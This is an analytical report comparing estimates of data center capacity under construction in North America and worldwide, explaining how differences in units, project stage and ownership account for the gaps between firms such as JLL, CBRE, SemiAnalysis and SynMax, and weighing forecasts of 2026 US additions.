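# Gigawatts of data center capacity under construction and planned worldwide

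## What a gigawatt of data center capacity means and when a project counts

A data center is a building or campus of buildings that houses computers and supplies them with electricity and cooling. The industry measures data centers by power rather than floor space, because power usually limits how many machines an operator can run. In *North America Data Center Report*, Batson (2026) counted more than ten projects of at least one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), under construction in North America at the end of 2025. Many of the figures for how much more capacity is coming are from private firms, and these figures differ widely.

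In August 2026, the property firms JLL and CBRE published counts of North American data center capacity under construction. Steele (2026), in *Data center demand exceeds expectations*, gave JLL's figure of 66 GW. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) gave 7.5 GW sixteen days later. Part of the difference is geographic, since CBRE's figure covers eight metropolitan markets and JLL's covers the whole continent. The unit, the stage at which a project enters the count, and whose buildings the firm includes explain most of the remaining difference, here and in similar disputes.

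### The unit

Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, define critical IT power as the electrical capacity that servers and network equipment in the racks can use. Facility power also includes cooling, distribution losses and the building's other needs. Cooling can limit IT capacity too. DC Byte, a firm that tracks data center markets, notes in its *Glossary* (2024) that a hall may have enough electricity for more servers but not enough cooling.

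Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, links the two measures. It is the total power entering a data center divided by the power its IT equipment uses, so

facility power = critical IT power × PUE.

A campus with 1 GW of critical IT power and a PUE of 1.25 needs 1.25 GW from the grid or its own generators. At the same PUE, a 1 GW grid connection supports 0.8 GW of IT equipment.

Actual ratios vary. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, found an average PUE of 1.52 among the operators they surveyed, and 1.45 at the respondents' largest sites. Recent builds routinely reach 1.3 or better where design and climate allow. Weighted by site size, the average is 1.36, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). The lower figures probably suit a pipeline best, since most of its capacity is new and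 large. At these ratios, confusing IT power with facility power distorts a total by between a third and a half, which is significant but too little to explain the difference between 7.5 GW and 66 GW.

PUE counts fans inside a server as IT equipment, a flaw that Patel and colleagues point out. An operator who removes the fans can therefore save electricity and still see the ratio get worse. The survey figures for PUE are annual averages, whereas a grid connection has to cover the hottest hour of the year. Utilities may quote capacity in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which measure all the current a supply must carry, including the part that does no useful work. DC Byte typically uses MW for IT load and MVA for the incoming feed.

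Capacity is also easy to confuse with energy. A gigawatt is a rate of energy use, so a steady draw of 1 GW for a year adds up to 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). To convert capacity to energy, an analyst has to assume how much of the capacity is used on average. Patel and colleagues take a cluster that needs 28.4 MW of critical IT power, assume it uses 80% of that on average, and multiply by a PUE of 1.25. The two factors cancel, so the site draws about 28.4 MW from the grid on average, or roughly 249,000 megawatt-hours a year. They similarly convert a forecast of 90 TWh a year to about 10 GW of critical IT capacity. With a PUE of 1.5, the same 10 GW would use about 105 TWh a year.

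The world's data centers used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency figure reported in Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. That is an average draw of about 55 GW. JLL's 66 GW for North America alone is larger, but the new sites will draw less than that on average because they will not run at full capacity all year. Neither JLL nor CBRE specifies in its August release whether its megawatts are IT power or facility power.

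### The stage

A developer usually starts a project by securing a parcel of land, which appears in county property records, and asking the utility how much power it can have and when. The request then joins a queue. ERCOT, the main Texas grid operator, groups the requests in its queue by stage in its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026). A request is listed under "no studies submitted" until the developer supplies enough information for a review. ERCOT then reviews and approves the planning studies, later grants approval to energize, and finally lists the load as "observed energized" once it sees the site running.

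Developers seek zoning and building permits alongside the power request, as well as air permits if the site will burn gas for its own electricity. *Data Center Dataset Schema and Definitions*, by Scollard of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, lists eight statuses that a project can hold before construction, from "disclosed" to "local approval".

After that, much of the evidence comes from satellite images. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the work by Patel and colleagues, uses them to track sites, and its *Datacenter Industry Model* describes what its analysts look for. Grading, foundations and steel show that construction has begun. Builders then put up the shell, or bare building, and fit it out with electrical and cooling equipment. At this point, the generator yards and the size of the cooling plant indicate the planned capacity. Substations and transformers then bring power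 to the site, which shows up in utility filings. Finally, servers arrive and the site carries a live IT load, which SemiAnalysis checks against its estimates of chip shipments.

*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that a project can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. A developer can issue a press release at any point in that time, so readers can learn little about a project's progress from the word "announced". The paper gives the example of the Cloudburst campus in San Marcos, Texas. The developer announced 1.2 GW in February 2025, before it had secured many of the approvals. It broke ground on a first phase of 50 MW that November, and work on the shell had not begun by June 2026.

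The other common words are only a little firmer:

- **Planned** has no fixed meaning. It often takes in everything that a developer intends to build. In Wood Mackenzie's dataset it is the capacity of a site at full build-out, and Scollard gives the phase now in development a separate field.
- **Committed**, as DC Byte uses it, describes capacity that the firm is highly confident will arrive, because the developer has land, power and government approval or else a strong record. Construction need not have started, and the space need not have a tenant. Capacity without those elements is "early stage".
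- **Under construction** starts at different moments for different firms. Wood Mackenzie begins at groundbreaking and continues until testing ends. DC Byte's glossary reserves the term for capacity whose mechanical and electrical plant is going in. A steel frame with no chillers would be under construction for Wood Mackenzie and, most likely, committed for DC Byte. CBRE's *State of the Market*, the full report behind the 7.5 GW, offers no definition.

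The project stages included in a total can affect it much more than the choice of unit. In the first quarter of 2026, pre-construction projects made up 80.5% of the US pipeline and projects under construction made up 6.9%, according to DC Byte (2026). Counting both would give a total nearly thirteen times as large as counting only projects under construction.

Applications in the Texas queue from large power users, most of them data centers, totaled 445.8 GW in April 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. Of this total, 321 GW had no studies submitted, 93.7 GW was under review, 22 GW had met the study requirements, and 3.2 GW had approval to energize but was not yet operating. Only 5.9 GW, a little over 1% of the total, was observed energized.

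Even that last figure is the sum of each site's highest recorded consumption, and consumption in any given month can be lower. In its March 2026 slides, ERCOT compared 9,042 MW of approvals to energize with a monthly peak of 3,883 MW. (The slide dates the peak to March 2025, which may be an error for 2026.) Some of the approved sites had not started up.

### The owner

A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large cloud or internet services, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta. When it builds and owns a data center for its own use, the industry calls this self-build or owner-occupied capacity. In the other main arrangement, colocation, an owner leases space to other companies. Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Report 2025* (2025) adds a third, the powered shell, where a developer typically supplies the building and its power connection and the occupier installs the rest.

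Property brokers have traditionally tracked the leased market because that is where they do business. CBRE still labels its market tables "wholesale", the industry's term for large blocks of leased space, which suggests that they exclude buildings hyperscalers own. JLL includes those buildings, which account for 28 GW of its 66 GW total.

The same choice affects how secure the pipeline looks. Capacity is preleased when a tenant has signed for it before completion. JLL reports a broader measure, precommitment, which Batson defines as either a binding lease or owner-occupied development, so a self-build site counts as fully precommitted from the day work starts. JLL's 95% precommitted and CBRE's 80% preleased therefore measure different things. Excluding the 28 GW of owner-occupied capacity from JLL's figures, about 91% of the remainder has a tenant, which is closer to CBRE's share but still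 above it.

Ownership can also cause double counting. As Steele describes, AI companies lease capacity from hyperscalers, and hyperscalers lease it from neoclouds, the newer firms that rent out AI chips. Adding up companies' announcements may count the same building under its developer, its tenant and its tenant's customer.

### One campus in several ledgers

Suppose a developer announces a campus with 1,000 MW of IT capacity and a PUE of 1.25. It is building 300 MW of that capacity and has leased 240 MW of the 300 MW to a tenant. Each entry below follows from the definitions above.

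| Who is counting | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement tracker | 1,000 MW | Full build-out, from the press release |
| Property broker | 300 MW under construction, 80% preleased | The phase being built and its lease |
| Utility, in its request queue | 1,250 MW | Facility power at full build-out |
| Utility, at the meter | 0 MW | No servers running yet |

The broker would also list 60 MW as still available. CBRE defines net absorption as space newly occupied minus space newly vacated, so the broker would record none under that definition because the tenant has not moved in. A firm that counts the whole campus once ground breaks would report 1,000 MW under construction, while this broker would report 300 MW.

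If a hyperscaler built the same campus for itself, a broker that counts only leased space would count none of it, while JLL's method would give 300 MW, all of it precommitted. Developers often announce several projects in parallel to see which can get permits and power fastest, as Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* reports, and utilities receive "phantom" requests for load that may never appear. If this campus's developer asked three utilities for power but meant to build only once, the three queues would total 3,750 MW.

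The utility will have reserved 375 MW for the first phase when it opens. If the tenant uses an average of 80% of its 240 MW, the whole site will draw about 240 MW on average, or about 2.1 TWh a year.

### The four firms

CBRE and JLL are global commercial property companies. They arrange leases, sales and financing, and manage buildings, for clients that include data center owners and tenants. CBRE credits its data center figures to its research department and the unit that serves those clients. JLL uses its own research team, and Batson cautions that the firm has not independently verified its sources. Both companies earn fees from the kind of deals their reports describe, so they see leasing up close but also have some interest in a strong market.

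Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) gives its pipeline in IT capacity and separates a "firm pipeline" from longer-term plans. Synergy, now part of TechInsights, sells quarterly market data by subscription. It studies the data centers of the major cloud and internet companies, follows more than 320 colocation companies, and uses hardware sales to estimate what other businesses keep on their own premises.

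SemiAnalysis sells a data center model, updated quarterly, that measures the capacity of more than 5,000 individual facilities in critical IT power. The company tracks each facility through permits, property records, satellite images and freedom-of-information requests. It gives little weight to an announcement until the developer has secured at least two of land, power and permits.

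## Property brokers' counts from CBRE and JLL, by market and region

### CBRE's eight markets

CBRE counts wholesale colocation capacity in eight metropolitan areas: Northern Virginia, Atlanta, Dallas-Fort Worth, Phoenix, Chicago, Silicon Valley, Hillsboro in Oregon, and the New York area. In mid-2026, CBRE put the finished capacity in these markets at 10,903 MW, a third more than a year earlier. Only 148 MW of it was available to rent. Another 7,481 MW was under construction, and tenants had leased 80.4% of that.

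Atlanta, with 2,882 MW under way, and Northern Virginia, with 2,420 MW, account for 71% of the construction. This is the first time CBRE has ranked Atlanta ahead. Northern Virginia still has about two and a half times as much finished space as Atlanta, but shortages of land and permits have slowed its growth.

The headline increase of 24.8% in six months starts from a low base. CBRE's *Fast-Growing North American Data Center Market Set Records in 2025* (2026) gave 5,994 MW under construction at the end of 2025, down from 6,350 MW a year earlier and the first decline since 2020. A 24.8% increase from 5,994 MW gives the 7,481 MW of mid-2026, which is 17.8% above the end-of-2024 figure. Growth since 2021 is much larger. CRE Daily's *Data Center Demand Doubles as Frontier Markets Surge* puts the pipeline at roughly 12 times its 2021 size, which implies about 620 MW then.

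The amount under construction rose by 1,487 MW in the first half of 2026 because developers started more projects rather than finished fewer. Finished space grew by 1,471 MW over the same period, so developers must have started roughly 3 GW, about half of everything they had under way at the end of 2025.

CBRE also describes the unleased part of the pipeline as about six months of demand. About 1,466 MW under construction had no tenant, which roughly equals the 1,456 MW of net absorption in the first half of the year. But net absorption counts space when tenants move in, often long after they lease it, whereas space stops counting as unleased when tenants sign.

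A rough estimate of signings gives a shorter period. If the preleased share at the end of 2025 was between the 74.3% of mid-2025 and the 80.4% of mid-2026, leased space under construction grew by 1.2 to 1.6 GW in the following six months. Tenants also moved into another 1.5 GW. If they had leased nearly all of that before it opened, they signed for around 2.7 to 3.0 GW in the half-year. At that pace, the unleased space under construction would last about three months. New projects keep adding to it, so it will not necessarily run out in either period.

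### How JLL's count grew from 8 GW to 35 GW

A year earlier, JLL's count was about the same as CBRE's. In JLL's midyear 2025 report, Batson counted 7.8 GW of colocation capacity under construction in 17 North American markets, 73% of it preleased. He listed another 31.6 GW as planned.

Even when their continental totals were similar, the two firms differed widely on individual cities. Batson reported 1,112 MW under construction in Atlanta, while CBRE's reported growth rate implies about 1,890 MW there at the same date. In Northern Virginia, JLL counted 5,574 MW of finished space, while CBRE reported 4,182 MW for early 2026. JLL's absorption figure for Northern Virginia included powered shells, which may explain part of the difference.

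JLL's next report put the total at 35 GW. Batson explains in a note that the firm had expanded its coverage of hyperscalers, included the buildings they own, and added more than 40 markets. It also restated its past figures to match. Nearly 60% of the 35 GW, or about 21 GW, was for lease, and the other 14 GW was self-build. Self-builds therefore account for about half of the 27 GW increase. The rest came from the added markets and from projects that started in the second half of 2025, but Batson does not give the split.

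Under its old method, JLL reported 2.2 GW of absorption for the first half of 2025. The restated figure is about 12.5 GW, since Steele describes the 25 GW absorbed in the first half of 2026 as double the level of a year earlier. Part of the apparent growth from 8 to 35 to 66 GW comes from the change in definition.

The table below gives JLL's three counts in GW. The figures marked "about" are calculated from its published percentages.

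| | Mid-2025 | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total under construction | 7.8 | 35 | 66 |
| For lease | 7.8 | about 21 | 38 |
| Owner-occupied | not counted | about 14 | 28 |
| In frontier markets | not reported | about 22 | about 51 |
| Share of the leased segment with a tenant | 73% | about 87% | about 91% |

### Precommitment and absorption

The last row leaves out self-builds, which JLL counts as fully precommitted. Without them, the precommitted share is 91% rather than 95% for mid-2026 (34.7 of the 38 GW for lease), and about 87% rather than 92% for the end of 2025. Tenants have therefore committed to a growing share of the capacity for lease, although the 73% for mid-2025 covers fewer markets.

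A commitment of this kind shows that someone intends to use the building, but it does not guarantee that the power will arrive on time or that the tenant will be able to pay. CBRE warns that much of the demand in newer markets is from AI-training companies with short operating histories, which makes long leases riskier. Its example is a 430 MW campus in Sullivan County, Indiana, leased entirely to the AI cloud company Fluidstack and financed with $5.7 billion of high-yield bonds. Steele says lenders charge two to three percentage points more on projects whose tenants lack a strong credit rating. Batson is less concerned, estimating that the riskier business models will make up less than 10% of future tenancy. Self-builds carry less credit risk, but a hyperscaler can slow its own project without breaking a lease.

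JLL's 25 GW of absorption in six months cannot mean that users moved into that much space. North America had 39 GW of finished capacity at the end of 2025, and only about 1% of it was vacant, so developers would have had to complete nearly all of the 25 GW between January and June. They completed only 9 GW in all of 2025.

The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Austin and San Antonio, where Steele reports that developers completed 1.7 GW in the half-year while the market absorbed 796 MW. If absorption meant occupation, about 900 MW would have stood empty in that one market, more than a 1% vacancy rate allows for the whole continent. More likely, tenants had committed to much of the new space earlier, and JLL had already counted it as absorbed.

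Batson wrote in mid-2025 that virtually all absorption came from preleasing, and Data Center Frontier's *Reports* describes the 25 GW as net new demand, with many of the larger tenants contracting for 2028. The 25 GW is therefore best read as new commitments, which makes it a poor match for CBRE's net absorption, even within one city. Steele gives 918 MW for Atlanta in the first half of 2026, but CBRE's Atlanta figure can be no higher than the 468 MW in Northern Virginia, its leading market. Self-builds may account for some of the difference.

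### How much of the rise to 66 GW is new construction

JLL's total rose by 31 GW in the first half of 2026, even though developers finished some projects, which removed them from the count. These included more than 2 GW in Dallas-Fort Worth and the 1.7 GW in Austin and San Antonio. So at least 35 GW must have entered the count in six months, about as much as JLL had counted under construction across the continent in December. Steele does not say how much of this was newly started and how much was already under way but newly found by JLL.

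JLL's market categories allow a partial check on CBRE's growth figure. *Data center sector enters hyperdrive as Texas prepares to dethrone Virginia* (2025), a JLL release from February 2026 with the wrong year in its dateline, defines frontier markets as those outside traditional hubs such as Northern Virginia, Dallas-Fort Worth and Silicon Valley. The frontier markets' share of construction rose from 64% at the end of 2025 to 77% in mid-2026. JLL's figures imply that construction in the traditional hubs also rose, from about 12.6 GW to 15.2 GW, or roughly 20%. CBRE found a rise of 24.8% in its eight markets over the same period. The lists of markets differ and JLL includes self-builds, but the similar rates suggest that the growth in the traditional hubs is real.

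The other 28 GW of the increase is in frontier markets, where JLL's coverage is newest and CBRE's figures can't be used as a check. JLL's absorption figure suggests that some of it reflects decisions made before 2026. Committed capacity under construction rose from about 32 GW to 63 GW, and most of the 3.7 GW completed in Texas was probably committed too. So about 34 GW of committed capacity was added to the count, but only 25 GW of commitments were new. If both figures cover the same projects, at least 9 GW already had a tenant or an owner-occupier before January. Some of those projects may be new construction that began after the lease was signed, while others may have been under way for months before JLL added them.

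Most of the 35 GW could still be new. But the published figures do not show that North American developers started 35 GW in half a year, and projecting that pace forward would be a mistake.

### Texas, Virginia and the frontier markets

Texas accounts for much of the increase. At the end of 2025, the Texas markets on Batson's map had about 4.5 GW of finished capacity, and JLL counted 6.5 GW under construction in the state, for a total of 11 GW. By mid-2026, Steele put the combined total at 26 GW. Completing a building only moves it from one category to the other, so the extra 15 GW must have entered JLL's count during those six months. Virginia had 13 GW on the same measure.

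Dallas-Fort Worth is the only Texas market among CBRE's primary markets. CBRE's *Global Data Center Trends 2026* (2026) found 717 MW under construction there early in the year, 88% of it preleased. JLL's figures imply up to 18 GW under construction across Texas, after subtracting completed capacity. Texas therefore explains a large part of the gap between the two firms' North American totals.

West Texas has gained the most from the move to frontier markets, followed by places such as Ohio, Louisiana, Indiana and the Carolinas, according to BD+C's *Data center demand likely to be strong through at least 2028*. Neither West Texas nor Columbus, Ohio, is among CBRE's eight primary or eight secondary markets, although CBRE expects West Texas to be one of the five largest colocation markets in North America by 2028. Columbus had 3,541 MW of finished capacity in Batson's year-end count, and hyperscalers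 owned nearly three-quarters of it.

Texas leads Virginia in megawatts, but Virginia has more sites. Pew Research Center used the Data Center Map directory in February 2026 to count 287 planned data centers in Virginia and 170 in Texas. The "planned" category includes sites under construction and land that developers are holding for later. The Texas projects are probably much larger, though differences in coverage between the sources may also contribute to the change in ranking.

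### World regions

CBRE's global report covers 16 markets, four from each of four regions regardless of size, so it includes Bogotá, with 44 MW, but not Phoenix, with more than 1,000 MW. It gives the markets' finished space and absorption but no regional totals for construction. World Property Journal's *Global AI Demand Drives Data Center Crunch, Construction Boom* puts their combined finished space at 16 GW but incorrectly calls them the world's 16 largest markets.

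The table shows CBRE's results for the year to the first quarter of 2026 alongside the regional forecasts in JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026).

| Region | Growth in finished space, CBRE's four markets | Net absorption, CBRE's four markets | Total capacity, 2025 to 2030, JLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 33% | 2,236 MW | 49 to 109 GW (all the Americas) |
| Latin America | 41.3% | 271 MW | included above |
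| Europe | 18.9% | 572 MW | 21 to 34 GW (with the Middle East and Africa) |
| Asia-Pacific | 13.4% | 609 MW | 32 to 57 GW |

Latin America has the highest growth rate, but from a base of under 1 GW, and most of the new space is in Querétaro, Mexico. North America accounts for 61% of the absorption in CBRE's sample, and JLL expects the Americas to have a similar share of the world's new capacity. Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Forecast Report* (2026) forecasts that developers will deliver 33 GW worldwide over two years, with 63% of it, or about 21 GW, in North America. It also forecasts annual growth of 17.8% for Europe and 24.6% for the world.

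North America's share of current construction may be even higher. MSCI, an investment data firm, counted more than 47 GW under construction worldwide in December 2025 (*The data center boom*, 2025). JLL's count of 35 GW for North America at about the same time would be roughly three-quarters of that, if the two firms use similar definitions. MSCI's total is also far more consistent with JLL's broad count than with the 6 GW that CBRE found in its eight markets.

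These firms disagree on how much capacity already exists. Knight Frank's growth rate implies a base of about 60 GW, MSCI's figures imply about 94 GW, and JLL's regions add up to 102 GW. JLL's total includes 31 GW of on-premises capacity, which companies run for themselves in their own buildings. Without it, the total would be 71 GW. Because the bases differ, applying one firm's percentage growth rate to another's base would be misleading.

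### China and other gaps

CBRE's 16 markets include none in mainland China, the Gulf states, India or Africa. Its four Asia-Pacific markets are Singapore, Tokyo, Hong Kong and Sydney. CBRE discusses India, Indonesia and the Malaysian state of Johor as emerging locations but leaves their capacity out of its totals. Because the sample omits several places where governments or large companies are building, its regional shares do not represent each region's share of world capacity.

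China is the most important omission. The *Global Data Center Report (2026)* from the International Data Center Authority, an industry body, estimates that data centers draw 8.5 GW in China, second to 29.2 GW in the United States. These figures measure electricity use, so they are of little help in estimating how much either country is building, and China could have far more capacity than it uses.

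IDCA's numbers also look somewhat high. Its global total of 67.7 GW equals 593 TWh over a year, while the International Energy Agency's figure for 2025 is 485 TWh. IDCA's ratio between the two countries may be more reliable than its figure for either one.

### JLL's global forecast and its North American count

In January 2026, JLL forecast that the world would add 97 GW between 2026 and 2030, including 60 GW in the Americas. Seven months later, it counted 66 GW under construction in North America alone. If developers finish all of it by the end of 2030, they will exceed the forecast for the Americas without starting another project. The 66 GW would add to the 3.7 GW or more that they completed in Texas in the first half of 2026.

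The two figures differ somewhat in scope because the forecast is a net change that includes on-premises capacity, which JLL expects to shrink by about 6 GW worldwide. That decline is too small to explain the gap. Either a substantial part of the 66 GW will open after 2030, or the January forecast was too low. The second seems more likely because most tenants now signing leases are contracting for 2028, although JLL also found that more than half of projects faced delays in 2025.

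JLL's original scenarios assume annual growth of 14% in the base case, 7% in the downside case and 20% in the upside case. From a base of 102 GW, the downside rate would add about 41 GW by 2030 and the upside rate about 152 GW. The North American pipeline alone is larger than global growth in the downside case. But JLL was still using its January forecast for Asia-Pacific in September, when Xinhua's *AI boom drives power demand as Asia-Pacific data center capacity to double* (2026) reported the same rise from 32 to 57 GW.

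## Operator and site tracking by Synergy and SemiAnalysis, and the dispute over 2026 delays

### Synergy's 45 GW

Synergy Research Group builds its count from separate records of hyperscalers, colocation firms and other businesses, while property brokers organize theirs by market. In July 2026, Synergy listed almost 1,500 large future data centers worldwide. Almost half were in the United States, where they would add about 45 GW of IT capacity, an average of a little over 60 MW each. Seven hyperscalers account for much of the growth, and another 67 companies are building data centers.

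Combining these records could count a leased building twice, and Synergy does not explain in its release whether it attributes the megawatts to the hyperscaler or the colocation firm. The total of 1,500 is also hard to compare with Synergy's earlier pipeline counts of 440, 504 and 770 sites, which covered only hyperscale data centers.

Synergy expects the US to hold well over half of the world's operating capacity for the next five years. The US has less than half of the future sites, so its sites are probably larger than average.

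Synergy's 45 GW pipeline is smaller than JLL's 66 GW under construction, even though a pipeline should also include projects that have not started. The difference between IT capacity and facility power could explain much of this gap. At a PUE of 1.36, 45 GW of IT capacity needs about 61 GW of facility power, which is close to JLL's figure if JLL is counting facility power. JLL also includes Canada.

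Synergy's count may also cover a shorter period than JLL's. Synergy predicts that US capacity will double in three years. The research firm BloombergNEF (BNEF) estimates that the US had just over 47 GW installed at the end of 2025, according to Utility Dive, so doubling would take roughly all 45 GW in Synergy's "firm pipeline." The pipeline therefore seems to cover only projects that will open by about mid-2029, while later phases fall under the "longer-term plans" that Synergy mentions but does not quantify. JLL's count could include some of those phases if builders have already broken ground on them.

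### SemiAnalysis's site ledger

SemiAnalysis builds its totals one site at a time. Its software monitors thousands of county, state and utility websites for filings, including scans of handwritten pages, and image-recognition models flag changes between satellite passes. SemiAnalysis records each site's capacity, operator and delivery date, then totals the entries by operator and region, with forecasts to 2032.

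In the last step, analysts estimate how many AI chips each operator will receive, convert them into power demand, and compare the result with the capacity of the operator's sites. If the chips need more power than the sites can supply, either the operator will have to find more space or the analysts have missed space it already has. This check is useful because the evidence about chips is largely independent of the evidence about buildings. It works best for the next year or two, since shipments further ahead are themselves forecasts.

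SemiAnalysis's two-out-of-three test keeps speculative projects out of the near-term forecast. Knuhtsen and colleagues prefer projects that meet all three conditions, and accept the following as evidence:

- **Land:** a purchase, a long ground lease or an exclusivity agreement.
- **Power:** a grid connection or generators procured for the site.
- **Permits:** construction approvals, plus air permits where the site will burn fuel.

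They also look for deposits on equipment with long delivery times. Projects that fail these checks tend to appear in the model in 2028 or later, so the filter affects the 2026 forecast much more than the 2030 forecast.

Such a filter removes most of the data center capacity requested in Texas. Knuhtsen and colleagues put total requests before the state's grid operator at more than 410 GW in April 2026, below the 445.8 GW that Data Center Frontier reported for the same month. The Texas grid's record demand is about 85 GW. Data centers made up over 87% of the requests, or roughly 357 GW, and SemiAnalysis regards 311 GW of that as phantom demand, which leaves about 46 GW. Speculative filings slowed after a state law, Senate Bill 6, began to require proof of site control and a study fee of at least $100,000.

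Wood Mackenzie's national figures are less extreme. Its *Newly added US data center capacity slows down considerably in Q4 2025* puts the disclosed US pipeline at 241 GW, with about 80 GW (33%) under active development. The company builds its list from disclosed projects rather than power requests, which probably removes many duplicates.

### The claim that half of 2026 capacity would be late

In February 2026, the data firm Sightline Climate found 16 GW of capacity due to open worldwide that year, with only 5 GW of it under construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that the other 11 GW showed no signs of construction and that a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. At that speed, none of the 11 GW, more than two-thirds of the total, could open by December. Sightline expected only 30 to 50% of the total to be late, so it must have expected some projects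 to go unusually fast or to be further along than they looked.

In April, Bloomberg used Sightline's US figures, which showed 12 GW due that year and 5 GW under construction. Within days, other outlets reported that half of the year's US data centers faced delay or cancellation. The investment bank Jefferies found a similar split, with work started on 12 of the 24 GW planned.

Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June with two objections. The first is that Sightline's sample leans toward large, publicly announced projects, many of them by inexperienced developers, and misses much of what established companies are building. They say the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW of their own data centers. But Sightline's 5 GW covers only projects due in 2026, while the hyperscalers' total may include buildings due in 2027 or later, which weakens the comparison.

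Results for 2025 are better evidence for the objection. Sightline counted about 6 GW opening worldwide that year, but JLL counted 9 GW completed in North America alone. The American Public Power Association reports that Goldman Sachs, using site data from the firm Aterio, put US additions at 8.5 GW. Even if all of Sightline's 6 GW was in North America, Sightline missed about a third of the capacity JLL counted there.

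The second objection is that most of the supposedly late capacity was never going to open in 2026. The two firms both found no construction at many of the sites, but they disagree on whether analysts should have expected those sites to open in 2026. Sightline's share of late projects may fairly describe developers' promises, but it is a poor guide to how much capacity will open.

### Two kinds of delay

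The 1.2 GW Cloudburst campus in Texas shows how a tracker can overstate a delay. The developer promised only the 50 MW first phase for 2026, initially by the third quarter and then by the fourth. Some public estimates list all 1.2 GW for 2026, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. They expect the first phase to slip, which would make those estimates show 1,200 MW of delay instead of 50 MW.

Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, which the developer STACK Infrastructure is building, is a well-funded project that has actually been delayed. The plan relied on two on-site gas plants, each of which would have been allowed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter federal rules. State regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and in March 2026 they postponed their decision and ordered a public hearing. Oracle withdrew the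 turbine applications in April and switched to fuel cells, which emit far less.

The fuel cells still need gas, but the state refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land. In May, federal regulators opened a full review, and the pipeline company told them it had no workable alternative route. In June, Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis had moved its estimate to 2029.

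Delays during construction tend to be shorter. At a New Jersey site for the AI cloud company Nebius, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months. SemiAnalysis estimates that it took ten or eleven, which was still fast by industry standards. Suppliers were late, and fitting the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer than putting up the shell.

BloombergNEF's *Six things to know about BNEF's new US data center capacity outlook* reports that hyperscalers take 5.3 years to develop a site and other companies take 8.4. Nearly all of the difference comes from the period before construction, which lasts 3 years for hyperscalers and 5.7 for the others, while the remaining work takes 2.3 and 2.7 years. The gap supports SemiAnalysis's decision to treat an unknown developer's announcement more skeptically than a hyperscaler's. It also suggests that a tracker can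 learn more from whether construction has begun than from the promised opening date.

### 14–16 GW or 21 GW

A week after the reply to Sightline, SemiAnalysis forecast that the US would add 21 GW in 2026 (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026, *US Grid Constraints*). The satellite data firm SynMax thought this too high. In July, it tested the forecast against land clearing, which it treats as the earliest visible proof that a project is real (*2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16*).

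About 2 GW of the 21 GW was on land that had not been cleared by July. Several more gigawatts would open in 2026 only if the projects finished before SynMax's predicted median completion dates. Each project has an even chance of doing so, but it is unlikely that all of them would finish early and no other project would run late. Excluding both groups leaves 14 to 16 GW. SynMax agrees with SemiAnalysis that projects already under construction are mostly on schedule, and finds the bottleneck in the steps before construction.

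Some of the disagreement may come from whether the figures measure total facility power or only the power used by IT equipment. SemiAnalysis's article charts data center demand as gross power, which probably includes cooling and other overhead. At a PUE of 1.3, 21 GW of facility power supports about 16 GW of IT equipment, the top of SynMax's range. SynMax does not say which measure it uses, but it reports that its data partner IIR also had 21 GW for the year, and it treats the figures as comparable.

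Sightline, SemiAnalysis and SynMax all sell the data they are defending, so each has a reason to present its rivals' numbers as naive, though that does not make any of the three wrong. SemiAnalysis's customers include hyperscalers, equipment makers and investors with large stakes in the buildout, and SynMax's article ends with a pitch for its platform.

Knuhtsen and colleagues also cite the stability of their forecast as evidence. Over six months, their estimate of North American self-build capacity at the end of 2026 moved by about 1%, and their colocation estimate by less than 5%. But SynMax has also kept to its forecast of 14–16 GW since January, and if the two firms are measuring the same thing, at least one of them is wrong. They also count as a success SemiAnalysis's prediction that the AI cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. In June, that prediction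 matched CoreWeave's own guidance, which is not the same as delivered capacity.

### Deliveries by November 2026

The best late-year evidence is from Goldman Sachs, which reported on November 24 that US data center capacity had grown by nearly 30% in the year to date, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). Earlier in 2026, Goldman Sachs forecast that capacity would reach about 95 GW by the end of 2027, with additions of 13.6 GW in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027. Subtracting those additions leaves about 45 GW at the end of 2025, close to BNEF's figure, so growth of nearly 30% is about 13 GW.

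CFi.CN's *高盛预测2028数据中心电力需求激增近三倍* (2026), a Chinese report on the same note, describes the 30% as growth in power demand from a year earlier. If capacity growth was also measured from a year earlier, some of the 13 GW may have opened in late 2025. The report also gives Goldman's forecast for all of 2026 as 18 GW.

| US additions in 2026 | Published | GW |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline, capacity due | By April | about 12 |
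| Goldman Sachs, scheduled | May | 13.6 |
| SemiAnalysis, forecast | June | 21 |
| SynMax, forecast | July | 14–16 |
| Goldman Sachs, updated forecast | November | 18 |
| Implied by Goldman's growth rate, year to date | November | about 13 |

The US had therefore probably added more by November than Sightline had listed for the whole year, including the projects it expected to be late. Goldman had also been too pessimistic about delays. It estimated that only 50 to 60% of the capacity due in the next one to two years would arrive on schedule, according to MarketScale's *Data centers drove half of US electricity demand growth in 2025*. At that rate, only 7 or 8 GW of the 13.6 GW in the May schedule would have arrived in 2026.

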